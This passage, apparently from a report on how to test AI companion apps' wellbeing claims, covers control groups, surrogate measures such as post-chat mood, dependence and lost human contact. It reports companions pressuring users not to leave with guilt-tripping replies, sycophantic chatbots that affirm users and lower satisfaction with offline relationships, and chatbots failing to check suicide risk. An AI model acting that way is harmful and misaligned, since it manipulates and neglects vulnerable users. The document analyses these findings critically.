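Cachia and Zhao work for the company, Flourish Science, and sit on its board, and De Freitas advises it and owns shares. The other three researchers, who declared no conflicts of interest, led recruitment and data collection at the three colleges. The team published its data and analysis code, so outsiders can recheck the numbers, but reanalysis can't make up for the missing control group.

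Flourish Science could fairly say that students who got the app ended six weeks with somewhat more positive feelings and a stronger sense of belonging than students who didn't. It would need another trial to say that talking to the AI caused these differences.

### Asking people what they expect

Researchers have known about this problem for years but have mostly not measured it. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* (Masurovsky, 2020) examined 19 trials of computerised brain training in healthy older adults, published from 2016 to 2018. Only nine had an active control group, and only four measured expectations at all. Of the six trials that reported far transfer, the result that companies most want to advertise, five had no active control and none had measured expectations.

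All four trials that measured expectations did so after the training. One question was "did your memory improve?" Answers given at that point mix what people expected with what happened to them, because someone whose memory really had improved would also say yes. Masurovsky still recommends such a questionnaire as a minimum, along with an active control that resembles the product, and encourages researchers to find valid ways to measure expectations earlier.

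*Perceptions of Brain Training* suggests that researchers choose a control activity from which the public expects similar benefits, measure participants' expectations during the trial, and then estimate how much those expectations contributed to the results.

The first is the easiest to apply to companions. A company could show 200 lonely adults a short video of its companion and another 200 a video of a guided journaling app. Each person would predict how a month's use would affect their loneliness, mood and sleep. If people expected the companion to relieve loneliness much more than the journal would, the company could make the journal sound more promising or try another activity. It should run this test before recruiting for the trial, and with people who won't be in the trial.

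During the trial, researchers could ask both groups the same questions about their expectations after one session, when people know what they have been given but have had little time to benefit from it. Adjusting the results for expectations afterwards is riskier, because if a companion really helps people in the first week, they will expect more from it in the second. Removing the effect of expectation would then remove some of the real benefit.

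The aim is to make expectations equal across groups, not to lower them. Masurovsky notes that expectations may have hidden part of a real improvement in one of the four trials. A company whose product works therefore also has a reason to measure expectations.

### When a customer's real alternative is nothing

A company could reply that a lonely customer late at night may be choosing between opening the app and lying awake, not between a companion and a journal. Green and colleagues accept comparisons with life as usual in effectiveness studies for much the same reason.

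A company that claims only that people who get the app do better than people who don't can test that claim against a group that gets nothing. Members of that group should be doing what customers would do without the app, so a waitlist best suits people who really are waiting for treatment. *Mobile Apps for Mental Health Issues* suggests that apps could give people a small benefit during that wait. Wysa's registered trial recruited patients who were waiting for treatment, so a group that waits without the app is a realistic comparison for them.

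Doing nothing is a poor comparison for an AI companion when customers have other options. If most buyers would otherwise phone a sister or go to a free campus group, they learn little from a waitlist trial about what they would gain by switching. A free app may only need to be better than doing nothing, but someone paying $99 a month has good reason to ask whether the paid app is better than a free one.

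A waitlist comparison also can't show why a product works. A company that says "Our AI understands you, so you feel less alone" is attributing the benefit to the conversation. Testing that claim requires comparing the product with another activity that lacks that kind of conversation.

A company that wants to make both kinds of claim can use three groups: the companion, an equally promising activity, and life as usual. Three of the nine trials with active controls in Masurovsky's review also had a group that did nothing, so the design is practical, though it costs more. In the invented trial at the start of this section, the company would publish the app's advantage over both waiting (0.33) and keeping a journal (0.10), and buyers could see that keeping a journal had produced 70% of the app's advantage over waiting.

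## Which measures can stand for wellbeing

Even a trial with a fair comparison group can mislead if the researchers measure something other than the benefit buyers want. Measuring how a companion affects users' wellbeing over six months takes six months. Measuring a user's mood after a chat takes one question, and the company already logs how long each chat lasts. This makes it tempting to substitute a quick measure for the slow one, as brain training companies did when they treated game scores as a sign of better memory.

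Medical researchers call such a stand-in a surrogate endpoint. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines it as something researchers measure because they expect it to predict how a patient "feels, functions, or survives". Blood pressure, for example, often stands in for strokes. Surrogates make trials smaller, shorter and cheaper, but small, short trials are less likely to reveal harm. Between 17% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition.

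### Prentice's condition

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate must do to replace the true outcome. As Weir and Taylor (2022) explain in *Informed decision‐making*, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. This requires the surrogate to capture everything the treatment does to the outcome. Once we know someone's surrogate score, knowing which treatment she had should not improve our prediction of her outcome.

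Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. In its simplest form, the condition is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

where the vertical bar means "given". The surrogate must also predict the outcome, since otherwise knowing it would be no use.

In a companion trial, Z could be whether a person got the companion or a journaling app, S their average mood after sessions, and T their wellbeing six months later. If the condition holds, then among people whose mood averaged 70 out of 100, companion users and journal keepers will have the same distribution of later wellbeing scores. If the companion users do worse, the companion must be affecting them in some way that the mood score doesn't capture, perhaps by keeping them up at night.

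Hardly any measure could pass this test exactly. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard. A surrogate can also pass the test for one treatment and fail it for another, as *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* points out. Evidence that mood is a good surrogate in exercise trials therefore wouldn't show that it is a good one in chatbot trials. The test is still useful as a reminder to look for any effect on wellbeing that the measure would miss.

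### Why correlation is not enough

If a company finds that users who feel better after chats also have higher wellbeing, it doesn't follow that making users feel better after chats will raise their wellbeing. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*.

A surrogate measure can mislead even when it correlates with wellbeing, because something else may cause both. A man with a secure job and close friends may enjoy his chats more and also be happier with his life, even if the chats do nothing for him. The product may also affect wellbeing without changing the surrogate. And people may react to the surrogate itself. Doctors often give stronger treatment to cancer patients whose tumours haven't responded, which can help those patients catch up. Similarly, a woman who still feels lonely after chatting with a companion might ring her brother, while one who feels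 comforted might not.

Breast cancer research shows that a measure can predict patients' outcomes without reliably showing whether a treatment improves them. When patients have drug treatment before surgery, the surgeon sometimes finds no remaining cancer. These patients have less than half the rate of later relapse and other serious events than those with cancer remaining (hazard ratio 0.44). But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on tumour clearance explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those later events.

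Other surrogates are much more reliable. In eight trials of one type of breast cancer treatment, the effect on survival without relapse explained 85% of the variation in the effect on overall survival. Researchers could establish this only because multiple randomised trials had measured both outcomes. Few companion trials have measured both mood after chats and lasting wellbeing, so nobody can yet reliably calculate how well effects on mood predict effects on wellbeing.

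Even a good surrogate can become less reliable when circumstances change. In advanced bowel cancer, the time until the disease worsened was an almost perfect surrogate for survival in ten earlier trials (98%). In a later analysis of 22 trials, the figure was 46%. Buyse and colleagues suggest that better treatments after the disease had progressed may have weakened the link.

### The heart drugs that raised deaths

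The standard warning about surrogate measures comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in the 1980s. People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those with many are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors also had a plausible mechanism. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that the extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that can kill within minutes. Drugs that suppressed the beats should therefore have saved lives.

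The researchers first gave each patient one of three drugs to see whether it reduced the extra beats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), it did in 75% of the 2,309 patients recruited by then. Only these patients went on to the main trial, where the researchers randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. The drug had therefore already improved the surrogate in every patient in the drug group.

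The researchers stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, early because too many patients were dying. The table shows the final figures, after an average of ten months, from the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989*.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
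| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Among people given the drugs, 8.3% died, compared with 3.5% of those not given them, or roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated. The drugs increased deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, which they were supposed to prevent.

Milder problems (fainting, heart failure and further non-fatal heart attacks) were equally common in both groups, so researchers who had counted only side effects and extra heartbeats would have thought the drugs were a success.

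*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the case to illustrate the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* lists other examples: fluoride treatment, which made bones denser but increased fractures, and hormone therapy after menopause, which improved blood fats but increased heart attacks.

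AI companions are far less dangerous than heart drugs, but claims about their benefits rely on the same kind of reasoning. The evidence that a better mood after a chat leads to a lasting improvement in wellbeing is also weaker than the evidence doctors had about extra heartbeats.

### What companion makers can easily measure

Time spent is the easiest thing to measure, but a company can increase it without making anyone happier. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o pose as a user on popular companion apps and say goodbye 1,200 times. In 37% of cases, the companion replied with a message that pressured the user to stay, such as "You're leaving already?" or a hint that it had a selfie to show. The researchers then tested such replies on 3,300 American adults. The replies increased chatting after the goodbye by up to 14 times,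 and people continued out of anger and curiosity, not enjoyment.

Those messages also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app. Time spent and retention (the share of users still using the app after some weeks or months) can therefore move in opposite directions, and a company could advertise whichever looked better.

Retention can stay high while wellbeing falls. People usually abandon things that don't help them, so retention seems a stronger sign of benefit, but they can also go on wanting something that they enjoy less and less. In the four-week British trial, Kirk and colleagues asked participants each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. This sadness rose by about 2 points a week on a 100-point scale, while participants' sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week. A user like this might keep her subscription for a year because leaving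 feels bad, and she would count as retained even if the habit cut into her sleep and lowered her wellbeing.

Satisfaction ratings have a similar problem. The same trial randomly assigned some participants to talk to the chatbot about emotional and personal matters and others to talk about British politics. The emotional group liked their chatbot slightly more over the month, by 2 points out of 100, and relied on it more, by almost 9 points. But they ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than the politics group (0.06 standard deviations). A company that chose between the two kinds of conversation by likeability would have picked the one with the worse result. The difference in emotional health was tiny, though, and may have arisen because talking about politics helped a little rather than because talking about feelings did harm.

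Many AI developers train their models on ratings from single conversations. Kirk and colleagues point out that warm chatbots look best in single conversations because their extra appeal fades with use. A chatbot that always takes the user's side in a quarrel might get excellent ratings every evening while the quarrel goes on for months.

Some researchers measure the bond between user and chatbot. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 users into five groups, from people who treated their AI as just a tool to people who felt very close to it. Group membership explained 34% of the variation in how far the AI met people's need for closeness, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. Part of the 34% may come from overlap between the questions, since people who say they feel close to a chatbot will probably also say it gives them closeness.

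The users with the strongest bonds were the least lonely, so this survey gives no sign that bonds do harm. But participants answered only once, and people who are less lonely to begin with may form bonds more easily. A bond could also deepen because a user has fallen out with her friends and has nobody else to talk to.

Mood straight after a session is the most reasonable of these surrogates, because feeling better is at least a small part of wellbeing. It is also the easiest to overinterpret. Someone who chats with her AI companion every night instead of having a difficult conversation with her husband may feel better after each session even as she grows unhappier with her marriage over several months.

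### Ratings by another AI model

Companies increasingly use another language model to score transcripts for empathy or quality. This is cheap, and the scores often agree with those of human readers. *Adapting from Downturns* (2026), a study of human crisis counsellors, used a model to score how well text conversations had ended. To check the scores, one of the study's authors compared 50 pairs of conversations with clearly different scores, and agreed with the model about which had ended better in 47 of them. This is good evidence that the model can recognise a conversation that ended well, but no transcript shows how the texter was doing a month later.

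Model judges can also score replies too highly. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), human experts and four models rated replies in 1,000 mental health conversations. The models ranked the replies broadly as the experts did but gave systematically higher scores.

Transcript ratings are more useful for finding unsafe replies. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) used GPT-4o to rate how chatbots responded to simulated users with different levels of suicide risk. Half of the ratings for checking risk indicated a high potential for harm because the chatbot hadn't established whether the user was suicidal or in danger. A company could fix that fault without waiting for a trial. But a good score can't support a claim that a chatbot improves wellbeing, because simulated users have no wellbeing to measure.

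A judge that reads one chat at a time may also miss harm that comes from repetition. A warm, patient reply at two in the morning deserves a high score on its own, but if it is the hundredth such reply in a row, the user may need sleep more than further conversation.

### How two effects can cancel out

An invented example shows how a companion could improve mood and still lower wellbeing. All the figures are in standard deviations.

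Say the companion raises people's usual mood after a session by 0.4, and each unit of mood adds 0.3 to wellbeing. It also reduces contact with other people by 0.5, and each unit of contact is worth 0.3 to wellbeing. Then

effect through mood = 0.4 × 0.3 = +0.12

effect through contact = −0.5 × 0.3 = −0.15

net effect = 0.12 − 0.15 = −0.03

A company that measured only mood would expect wellbeing to rise by 0.12, but it falls by 0.03. Prentice's condition fails here because, among people with the same mood, wellbeing is 0.15 lower in those with the companion.

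The answer depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. If each unit of contact were worth 0.2 instead of 0.3, the loss would be 0.10 and the companion would slightly improve wellbeing overall (+0.02).

The example also shows how companies could miss the harm without hiding anything. A trial needs about 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.4 improvement in mood, but about 35,000 to have the same chance of detecting the net loss of 0.03. A trial of 200 would also be large enough to detect the fall in contact, so researchers who can't run a huge trial should measure the likely ways a companion could do harm as well as those in which it could help.

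Manyara and colleagues recommend that researchers who rely on a surrogate in any trial consider recording the target outcome too, even if the trial is too small to give a conclusive result on it. The data can reveal harms and help others check the surrogate.

### The main wellbeing and loneliness scales

Researchers usually measure wellbeing itself with a questionnaire. The questionnaires below measure different things, so a companion could improve one score and leave another unchanged. Those for depression and anxiety measure illness, and a person with neither can still be lonely.

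| Scale | What it asks | Range | Smallest change that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Loneliness Scale, version 3 | 20 questions on how often people feel, for example, left out or close to others | 20–80 | No agreed figure |
| UCLA, nine questions | A shorter selection | 9–36 | About 3 points to exceed measurement error |
| UCLA, three questions | How often people lack companionship, feel left out or feel isolated | Usually 3–9 | No agreed figure |
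| Warwick-Edinburgh Mental Wellbeing Scale (WEMWBS) | 14 positive statements about the past two weeks, such as feeling useful or relaxed | 14–70 | Often put at about 3 points |
| Satisfaction With Life Scale | Five statements about life as a whole | 5–35 | No agreed figure |
| Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving, six-item version | Life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support | 1–7 | No agreed figure |

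Researchers usually measure loneliness with the UCLA scale, but they disagree about what its scores mean. *The Role of Functional Deficits, Depression, and Cognitive Symptoms* classifies a score of 45 as moderate loneliness, *Frailty Assessment and Its Impact on Loneliness among Older Adults* classifies it as high, and *Prevalence and predictors of loneliness among university students* classifies it as normal. A company that claims to have moved users "out of high loneliness" therefore needs to choose its cut-off before seeing the results and report it.

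Short forms of the UCLA Loneliness Scale are easier to fit into an app, but they can hide details and they differ from one another. *Loneliness and Healthcare Use in Older Adults* uses five questions with a range of 0 to 10, while Sahandi and Banks used the three-question version with a seven-point scale for answers. A "two-point drop in UCLA loneliness" could mean very different things in these studies.

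WEMWBS has no direct question about loneliness, though it includes one about feeling close to other people, so it suits a broad claim about wellbeing better than a claim that a companion makes people less lonely. Life satisfaction is an even broader measure. Some surveys measure it with a single question, scored from 0 to 10, and a person's answer may reflect their job or health more than anything an app could change in eight weeks.

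The full Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving has 54 questions. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used six of them, on a seven-point scale, to follow Character.AI users for about a year. The study averaged the six answers, which is convenient but lets changes cancel out. If a user agrees one point more with "I feel good most of the time" and one point less with "There are people who give me support and encouragement", her average stays the same, so researchers should publish the separate answers too.

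Published averages can also change between surveys because different people answered. Life satisfaction averaged 4.99 in the first Character.AI survey and 4.41 in the second, but only 439 of the 1,182 people returned, and those with lower wellbeing at the start were more likely to do so. This may explain some of the drop.

### What change a person would notice

A large enough trial can find a statistically significant difference that no user would notice. To find the smallest change that matters to people, researchers often ask participants whether they feel the same, a little better or much better, then see how much the scores changed among those who felt a little better. *The anchor design of anchor-based method* (Zhang, Xi and Huang, 2023) calls this a classical method.

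A different calculation finds the smallest change that is unlikely to be measurement error. If r is the scale's reliability, from 0 to 1, a common formula is

smallest reliable change = 1.96 × standard deviation × √(2(1 − r))

With a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.9, one person's score on the 20-question UCLA loneliness scale would have to change by about 9 points before the change could be reliably distinguished from measurement error. For the nine-question version, *Predictors and moderators of outcome of ICBT for loneliness* puts the threshold at 2.7 to 2.9 points, so three answers that are each one step milder would meet it. A reliable change isn't necessarily important, and this also applies to changes that meet the usual 3-point rule for WEMWBS, which is based mainly on measurement error.

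These thresholds apply to individuals, so a company can't judge a group average just by comparing it with them. In the Flourish trial, the app group's loneliness fell by 0.28 points more than the waitlist group's on the three-question scale. That could mean that 28 in every 100 users gave an answer one step milder to one question. It could also mean that most users didn't change and a few became much less lonely, which would be more valuable to those few. A company should report how many people in each group improved by a meaningful amount and how many got worse by the same amount.

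### Measures that don't rely on the user's opinion

Some effects of a companion should be visible in what people do. Researchers could count calls and messages to friends without looking at their content, or ask participants to let a phone record how often they leave home. A wrist tracker can estimate sleep. Schools record attendance, and employers record sick leave. Whether someone likes her chatbot doesn't bias these measures.

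Contact with other people is the most useful addition to a loneliness scale, but it is easy to measure badly. Zhang and colleagues asked Character.AI users how long they spent with others in person each day. The answers were self-reported, and the highest option was "more than 3 hours", so a user who cut that time from six hours to four would have given the same answer both times.

More contact isn't always better, either. Someone may spend less time with people because she has left a bullying group of friends, or miss work because she has finally gone to a doctor. Random assignment should make such events about equally common in both groups, unless the product causes them. Researchers can then use the records to see whether the groups' lives differ, but people still have to explain whether the difference is welcome.

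Kirk and colleagues tried another way to avoid relying on self-report. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot or simply leave. After a month of chats, 44% chose to say goodbye, and they reported much more sadness about parting than the others, which suggests that the goodbye measured attachment. But people also said goodbye fairly often to the coldest chatbot, and 15.8% of them felt worse afterwards, so behaviour can be as ambiguous as self-report.

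### When the user's report is the endpoint

One objection is that users are the authority on how they feel, so a user's report of her wellbeing is the outcome itself and needs no validation. The medical definition of a clinical endpoint that Weir and Taylor use supports this objection because it includes how a patient feels.

A user's self-report can serve as the endpoint only if it covers the feeling and the period that the company advertises. If a company claims that a chat will cheer people up, their mood after the chat is the right endpoint. If it claims that its companion makes people less lonely, that same mood score is only a surrogate, because the endpoint is how lonely they feel in ordinary life.

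Timing can distort the answers to even a well-chosen question. An app that asks about loneliness as a chat ends will reach users when they feel least lonely. At the end of a trial, answers can instead be too negative. In the British study, sadness about ending conversations rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. A wellbeing survey that week might have measured that sadness along with the effect of using the chatbot. Asking at random times of day, and again some weeks after the trial, reduces both problems.

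Users are more likely to give answers meant to please when rating companions than when rating most products, because they may care about the companion. If a companion asks "Have I made you happier?", a fond user may find it unkind to say no. Questions should come from researchers outside the app, and most should be about the person's life and not mention the companion.

Attachment could also give users a reason to protect the product. When Replika removed erotic roleplay, some users reacted with something like grief, as De Freitas and colleagues note. People who remember this may worry that a poor score will lead to another change or the loss of their companion. A comparison group doesn't solve this, because its members have no companion to defend.

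Even when users answer honestly, two loneliness scores can fall by the same amount for different reasons. One user might have more contact with people because she has made friends, while another might want less contact because her companion is enough. Some people would call both outcomes a success, and others would regard the second as a loss that the user no longer feels. Researchers can't settle that disagreement with a better questionnaire, but they can show which outcome occurred by also measuring how much contact people have and how much they want.

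## Whether a benefit claim must count dependence and lost human contact

A company might run a fair trial and find that its AI companion improved users' mood for six months, but never ask whether they saw less of their friends or could still cope without the app. On one view, the company can't yet say that its companion improves wellbeing, because that claim is about the net effect on a person's life and the trial didn't measure the likely losses.

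The two losses that matter most are displacement and dependence. Displacement means that a user spends time with the chatbot that they would otherwise have spent with other people. Dependence is harder to define, but roughly means that a user keeps wanting or needing the companion after it has stopped helping, or even when it is harming them.

### The case for counting the losses

A claim that an AI companion improves wellbeing should count dependence and lost human contact, because wellbeing includes friendships, sleep and control over one's habits. A drug company can truthfully say that a tablet lowers blood pressure even if it also causes nausea, because these are separate outcomes. But if a man feels calmer every evening and loses touch with his brother, both changes are part of his wellbeing, so a company that measures only the calm hasn't shown that his wellbeing improved overall.

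The same features may also produce both the benefit and the loss. A companion that is always available and never seems bored is comforting, but those qualities also make it easier to talk to than a tired husband. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied chatbots that often affirm whatever the user thinks. In five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants, these chatbots quickly gave people the kind of support they associate with close friends and family. After three weeks, users were almost as likely to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to their friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their offline social lives. Most people given a choice of chatbots still preferred the affirming kind, because it made them feel most understood. A company that measured only whether users felt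 understood would have counted this as a benefit and missed the lower satisfaction with offline social life.

Counting changes in human contact could also strengthen the company's claim. De Freitas suggests that people might use a companion as a secure base, a source of comfort that gives them confidence to deal with others. In the survey of American teenagers he cites, 18% had used AI companions to practise social interactions. If practice makes a shy teenager more willing to talk to classmates, a trial that measures only mood will understate the benefit. But De Freitas regards the secure base as the least well supported of the ways people might become attached to a companion.

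Researchers don't always need a separate measure of every loss. If they use a broad wellbeing scale and wait a year, a loss such as a user's contact with his brother should already have lowered his score. The requirement to count losses therefore mainly weakens claims based on mood, short trials or averages that hide a badly affected minority.

### Why some would leave harms to warnings

The main reply is that harms belong in warnings and safety rules. A bicycle maker can say that cycling improves fitness without subtracting the harm from injuries, and regulators can still require brakes. Similarly, a government could require companion apps to have age limits and crisis referrals while letting companies advertise benefits they have proved. Most official action against companion makers already concerns safety, not benefit claims.

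A company can't prove that its product is harmless, because critics can always think of another harm to test for. And people depend on many good things, such as their glasses or their spouse, so a user who would miss her AI companion isn't necessarily worse off for having it.

This reply works for narrow claims. "Users feel less lonely after a chat" can be true even if those users go out less. The reply works less well for "improves wellbeing", which is a claim about overall effects. Similarly, if a bicycle maker claimed that its product makes people healthier overall, common enough injuries would clearly count against that claim.

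Leaving harms to safety rules also creates a practical problem, because a regulator can't write a sensible warning about dependence unless somebody has measured it. A long randomised trial of benefit is one of the best opportunities to do that. Researchers should therefore measure dependence and contact with other people in such trials, whichever side is right about advertising.

### What the MIT and OpenAI trial can and can't show

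*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week experiment that measured emotional dependence on a chatbot, time with other people, loneliness and problematic use. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to nine conditions, which combined three ways of using ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or on any topic they liked).

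Every condition included a chatbot, so the trial can show whether voice is better than text, but not whether people would have been better off without a chatbot.

The researchers changed their account of the results between versions of the paper. In March 2025 they wrote that participants were less lonely on average after the study, especially those who had talked to the engaging voice, but that long daily use could "reinforce negative psychosocial outcomes". OpenAI summarised the voice results similarly, saying that brief use was associated with better wellbeing and prolonged daily use with worse. In the abstract of the October 2025 revision, the researchers reported no significant effects of the experimental conditions, and wrote that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

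The revised version describes the experiment's findings more accurately. Participants were randomly assigned to use a version of ChatGPT with or without a voice, and to discuss personal matters or not, and those differences had no detectable effect. Without a comparison group that didn't use ChatGPT, the average fall in loneliness is weak evidence about ChatGPT's effect.

The researchers also didn't randomly assign how long people used the chatbot. Suppose a woman's boyfriend moves out in the second week. She talks to ChatGPT for longer each night and ends the month lonelier than she began it. The data would link her heavy use to her loneliness even if the chatbot had comforted her. Fang and colleagues accounted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps with people who were already lonely but not with those whose lives got worse during the trial.

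In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang said the team was wary of people concluding that more use will necessarily have bad consequences.

The revised abstract doesn't prove safety either. Participants used the chatbot for an average of about five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under half an hour. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures that put average use of Character.AI at more than an hour a day. We can't learn much about people who spend their evenings with a companion from a month of such light use.

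### Character.AI users a year later

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 adults who had already chosen to use the companion platform Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. The researchers looked at how intensively participants used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how much personal information they shared.

Use at the start had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later, but the researchers found indirect links. People who used the chatbots more at the start also tended to use them more a year later, and people who used them more at that point had lower wellbeing. Multiplying these two associations gives an indirect link of −0.03 standard deviations for intensity of use and −0.02 for each of the other two measures. These indirect links are statistically significant but very small.

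The researchers then examined whether time with other people might explain why heavier users had lower wellbeing in the second survey. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much of the link is accounted for by in-person contact and how much is not.

| Use of chatbots at follow-up | Link through in-person contact | Remaining link with wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship | −0.02 | −0.05 |
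| Sharing personal information | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that lower in-person contact mainly explains the links, because the figures in the first column are statistically significant and those in the last column aren't. But the figures in the last column are more than twice as large, though less certain. If the figures are taken at face value, contact accounts for only about 25% to 30% of the links.

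The order of events is also unclear. In-person contact was supposed to connect chatbot use to wellbeing, but the researchers measured it only in the second survey, at the same time as the other two. They can't tell whether people's contact had fallen during the year, as displacement requires, or had always been low. Someone who became depressed in month ten might have stopped seeing friends and turned to Character.AI, which would produce the same figures.

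Dropout is a further problem, because 63% of the original group didn't return. Most of them had stopped using the recruitment site, which is more reassuring than if they had quit because of the study. But intensive users were less likely to return than light users, so the follow-up underrepresents the people most likely to be harmed. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this by using each person's age, use, wellbeing and other answers to estimate their chance of returning. That can't correct for anything they didn't ask about, such as a breakdown or a new relationship.

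Another 108 of those who returned had given up Character.AI. The researchers counted their use as zero, and the results were similar when these users were excluded. It would have been useful to know why they stopped, since leaving because one has made friends is a good outcome, but it counts as a failure if success is measured by retention.

### Does loneliness lead to companion use, or the reverse?

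With more than two surveys, researchers can check which change tends to come first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the researchers surveyed people every four months. Of the 2,149 people who took part at least once, 979 completed all four surveys. At any one time, between 26% and 30% used chatbots for social purposes, such as regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

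The results depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. When they used a single question about feeling emotionally isolated, they found that people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and that people who increased their use then felt more isolated. When they used a broader measure of social connection, they found that less connected people turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a later loss of connection.

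If companions were replacing people's friends, we would expect the broader measure to fall too. But that measure is more stable than the single question, so it may take longer than four months to change. Alternatively, chatbots may leave a person's friendships intact but make them feel less satisfying, as in the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues.

Folk and Dunn also asked about events that could make someone both lonelier and more likely to use chatbots, such as a breakup or a move. None of these events predicted more chatbot use, so they are a little less likely to explain the link between loneliness and chatbot use. But no survey can cover every cause, and the researchers urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

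Pooling more studies of this kind won't settle the question. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a meta-analysis of 21 papers that also found links in both directions. If most of those studies share the same weakness, combining them gives a more precise estimate of a link that may not be causal.

Surveys disagree on whether using AI companions is associated with higher or lower wellbeing. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), heavy Character.AI users with small social networks had lower wellbeing, especially if they mainly wanted companionship. But *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which companion use was associated with higher wellbeing, most strongly among the loneliest people. The disagreement matters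 because lonely people are the customers companion makers most want to reach.

### Evidence from experiments

The best evidence that AI can displace human contact comes from the experiment in which Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks. These users reported more frequent in-person interactions (by 0.18 standard deviations) and more social support (by 0.10) than people who gave up the assistants for one day. The difference in time spent socialising wasn't significant on average, but it grew over the two weeks.

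People's accounts suggest how this happened. About 8% described going to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking a relative for a recipe. Another 9% said they had more free time or fewer distractions. But 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives.

The experiment has weaknesses. People in the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI, compared with $5.71 in the other group, and 86% of them completed the final survey of the two weeks, against 74% of the other group. They also knew what they had given up and may have expected to become more sociable. A companion might also displace more human contact than a general assistant, because it offers company directly, or less, because some of its users have few people to see.

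For dependence, the strongest evidence is the four-week British trial by Kirk and colleagues. Over the month, 23% of participants came to like their chatbot less but felt sadder when conversations ended, a pattern the researchers treat as a sign of dependence forming. Warm chatbots led to this pattern in one extra person for every 23 who used them instead of cold ones. When the researchers compared warm chatbots and emotional conversations with cold chatbots and political ones, the difference was one extra person in every 11.

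Someone can be sorry to finish a study without being dependent on the chatbot. But people with warm chatbots also became more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, with no detectable gain in emotional or social health. Under the net-benefit view, even mild signs of dependence count against a product with no benefit to offset them.

The trial also suggests that dependence and displacement don't always occur together. The warm chatbots made people more attached but not measurably less connected to others, at least when they used the chatbot for only a few minutes a day.

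Guingrich and Graziano found, as they had predicted, that Replika was no more habit-forming than word games. But their participants were given Replika and hadn't chosen it, so the result tells us little about people who seek out a companion, who may be more prone to dependence.

Better measures of dependence would help. The scoping review notes that researchers either adapt questionnaires about social media or phone addiction or write their own, and that some of these may not distinguish emotional dependence from practical reliance. An accountant who feels lost when ChatGPT is down may only be worried about a deadline. Researchers studying companions should ask whether people have tried to cut down and failed, whether they have lost sleep or missed plans, and how they feel when they can't reach the companion.

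### When the companion goes away

Harm from dependence may appear only when a product changes or closes, usually after a trial has ended. Pang and colleagues write that when Replika removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, moderators of the main Replika forum posted suicide hotline numbers at the top of the page for grieving users. The company later restored the feature for existing users.

People might also grieve for a good friend, so grief doesn't prove that the companion was bad for these people, and the years of comfort may have been worth the pain at the end. But a company can change a companion's personality, which doesn't usually happen to a human friend, and the companion can disappear if the company closes. A company that claims a lasting benefit should therefore know what happens to people who lose access, including those who didn't want to stop.

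Pang and colleagues interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with AI and concluded that a companion amplifies the emotional state a user is already in. That would explain why the same app seems to help one person and harm another. But all 30 were still in their relationships and came from one Chinese-language online community, so the study missed people whose relationships had ended badly. A trial could test the idea by measuring people's emotional state before they get a companion and using it to predict who will benefit.

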